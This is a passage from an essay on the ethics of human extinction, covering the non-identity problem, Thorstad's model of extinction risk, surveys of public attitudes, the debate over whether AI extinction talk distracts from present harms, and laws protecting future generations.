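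They can also disagree about what would count as survival. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with at least the moral status of humans, even digital ones. If happy digital minds replaced us, the total number of good lives might grow, but someone who cares about humanity itself could still mourn its end. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what the word means, notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival consists in. It adds that people often treat humanity as something like a corporate body, independent of its members.

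Humanity's final value can't be calculated by adding up lives, so it can't be used to convert extinction into a number of deaths for comparison with the chatbot's 60. An assessor would have to judge directly how much the loss of humanity matters, much as they would have to judge how much an honest election matters.

### The non-identity problem

Parfit also described the main difficulty in saying that a policy harms future people. Who is born depends on exactly when the parents conceive, because even a short delay usually brings together a different sperm and egg. A major policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have been born without the policy.

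Suppose a government lets farmers exhaust a region's groundwater. Two hundred years later, the inhabitants have hard lives that are still worth living. If the government had conserved the water, those inhabitants would never have existed, and other, better-off people would have lived there. The policy seems wrong, but it hasn't made any of the inhabitants worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

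Extinction is a more extreme case, because no later people would exist. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes a principle, attractive to many philosophers, that an outcome can be worse for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes being compared. On this principle, the 10^16 people who might have lived lose nothing when humanity dies out. The calculation then excludes the 100 billion lives in the table and counts only the 80,000 present lives. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses a smaller case, a third child she could have had but didn't, whom few people would regard as a victim.

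In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar result from contractualism, which judges actions by whether people could justify them to one another. She considers four possible objections to extinction and accepts two: that it would cause existing people pain or early death, and that it would traumatise them. She rejects the other two, which concern unborn people and the loss of civilisation, because they are not the kind of objection contractualism recognises. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, from "further-loss views" like Parfit's. On a third view, extinction would be an improvement.

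The groundwater case is the usual reply to the person-affecting view. If a policy can be bad only when it is worse for someone, exhausting the water would be acceptable, which few people believe. The case is a good reason to reject the view in its simplest form, but it doesn't justify counting the absence of 100 billion future people as a harm. A government could have a duty to leave good conditions for whoever lives later without having a duty to ensure that many people do.

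The Oxford philosopher John Broome has argued that this neutrality about adding people is unstable. Creating a person with a very happy life is better than creating the same person with a mildly happy one, so the two can't both be exactly as good as creating nobody. Neutrality must instead mean that adding the person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. But then a policy that adds people and slightly harms those who already exist may not count as worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because the supposedly neutral addition cancels out a real harm.

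Another reply starts with a couple who know that any child they conceive now would live briefly and in agony. Most people think the couple have a reason to wait. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, it seems a good life should count in favour. Defenders of the person-affecting view answer that the suffering child would exist to complain, but a happy child who is never conceived would not. That explains the difference fairly well, but it doesn't resolve the groundwater case, because the inhabitants have lives worth living and no better alternative.

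Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid the dispute by arguing that one can also improve the lives of a large future population that will exist in any case, for example by preventing a dictator from using superintelligent AI to rule indefinitely (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*). Mogensen replies in *Staking Our Future* that the non-identity problem returns, since different people would be born under the dictatorship than in a free society. He thinks this undermines the step from saying that an outcome would be best to saying that we must bring it about.

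Frick's view avoids the problem differently. Humanity already exists, so its end can be a loss even if no unborn person has a complaint.

### Thorstad's objection

Even someone who counts every possible life may have to give up the figure of 100 billion. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that additional good lives make the world better. He argues against combining the belief that extinction is very likely this century with the belief that making it less likely has astronomical value. If the risk stays high, humanity won't last long enough for its future to have that much value.

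In his simplest model, each century of human life has the value v, and each century brings the same chance r of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At an extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the future equals that of four centuries, compared with 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

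Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v.

The result does not depend on the risk r. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future that survival makes possible is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel out. Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only v, the value of one century.

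The estimate of 100 billion assumed that humanity would be almost perfectly safe once it had survived the year in question. The model gives a much lower figure for the sample catastrophe if the yearly risk stays at 1 in 10,000, or about 1 per cent a century. Humanity would then last another 10,000 years on average, far less than a billion. With 8 billion people who each live for a century, that makes 800 billion future lives, and cutting one year's risk by a tenth would save about 8 million of them. This is 12,500 times less than the original estimate, but it is still 100 times the number of present lives saved and far more than the chatbot's 60, so the ranking doesn't change.

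Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to his opponents. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, a 10 per cent cut in this century's 20 per cent risk is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. Lowering the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would be far more ambitious, but in the model without growth it is worth only five-ninths of the present century.

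### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life. Thorstad assumes that the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and then falls permanently.

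| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value of reducing extinction risk becomes very large only if the danger is short and later centuries are extremely safe. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do everything she can to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

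Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in detail how. A world government might take extinction more seriously than separate countries do, but China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so counting everyone's lives rather than only their own citizens' would make prevention less than seven times as important to them. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the greatest risks come from new technology.

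His paper discusses AI only in a footnote, which is an important gap. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, argues that superintelligence is a danger humanity faces once, when the technology arrives, not every century. If people survive its arrival, a benign system might remove the other risks. This is possible but speculative, and the same technology could create new dangers.

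In an online discussion, Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils can restore astronomical value. In the sample case, a 1 per cent chance that humanity will soon be safe enough to have 10^16 descendants raises the benefit from 8 million expected lives to about 1 billion. The model is therefore more useful for exposing a hidden assumption than for proving that the value is small.

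Thorstad has also questioned how large future populations will be, because birth rates fall as countries get richer. When Mathers (2025) asked for replies to Thorstad in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt commented that low fertility is unlikely to last, since people who want large families will have more descendants. Greenblatt added that some people already hope to create vast numbers of digital minds.

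### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people would answer his question. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

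The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
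| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad. The other versions of the scenario suggest two reasons. People focus on the immediate deaths, so extinction stands out more when the victims are animals or when people are sterilised rather than killed, although the US result for sterilisation was not statistically significant. They also tend not to think about the distant future unless somebody mentions it. Among 28 people who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

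Schubert and colleagues think that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected carefully. That may be true, but a reminder to consider the long term also gives participants a hint about which answer the researcher expects. The version with a wonderful future also guarantees that humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe, whereas the basic question leaves participants to guess whether it would. Some of the 77 per cent may simply have thought a catastrophe with a guaranteed recovery was less bad.

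In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of 185 Americans asked about extinction on its own agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

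The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. They said the chance would have to reach 30 and 40 per cent respectively for preventing extinction to become the top priority. The sample risk is about 1 per cent a century, far below both thresholds.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. Asking some people first about a danger to a city of one million lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Other participants took a short course in multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Neither experiment raised the priority of extinction relative to everyday issues. People may have fixed priorities, or they may care more about those suffering now, which the study did not examine closely. The samples were recruited online and the Chinese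 one had only 143 people, so the percentages are rough.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the AI debate say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites this warning but objects that even a focus on immediate harms can overlook poorer countries. It also criticises wealthy people for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

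Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the charge that talk of extinction prevents action on present harms. Such talk supposedly does so by increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives too much influence over policy, letting companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that it increases hype and investment, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, but the group's objection to the causal claim is sound.

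Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on individuals. In three experiments during 2024, 10,800 people in the US and Britain saw no headlines or read five on one theme: AI's threat to humanity's existence, its present harms, or its benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

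Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants considered more likely than extinction throughout. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This pointed towards distraction, but it was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such fall.

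These results are good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out readers' other fears, at least after five headlines. They are much weaker evidence about governments and companies, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while a parliament has limited time and a safety team has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

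Legislation gives some support to both sides. California passed its law on companion chatbots within weeks of its law on catastrophic risk, so one did not prevent the other. In Europe, however, the Code of Practice kept loss of control as a compulsory risk and dropped discrimination, though the Act's definition of systemic risk may explain that choice better than distraction does. A better test of distraction would track budgets and staff over several years.

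### Laws for people not yet born

Future people can't vote or complain to a regulator, so a few institutions try to represent them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Declaration describes future generations as those who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Governments promise to consider these people's needs, use scientific evidence and forecasting in their planning, and avoid passing on foreseeable harms. The Declaration is not legally binding. The General Assembly will review progress at its session opening in September 2028.

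Wales has gone further with its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, which requires public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Each body must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives, and report on its progress. It must also consider the long term, try to prevent problems, and involve the people its decisions affect.

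An independent Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review their work. A body must follow the Commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to address the problem, and it must publish its response. The Commissioner cannot veto a decision, but can make it politically harder to defend. The Commissioner opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, for example, and the First Minister rejected it in 2019, citing its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands.

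Thorstad accepts that such institutions can make governments more patient, particularly about the climate, but doubts that voters would let them demand great sacrifices for the distant future. Neither the Declaration nor the Act requires such sacrifices. Both protect the conditions in which later generations will live, on the assumption that those generations will exist, so the question of whether 10^16 lives would be better than none does not arise. The non-identity problem does not arise either, because the protections apply to whoever is born.

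This makes the Welsh duty difficult to enforce in court. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to allow a challenge under the Act to a school closure, reasoning that the duty applies to a class of people and not to individuals.
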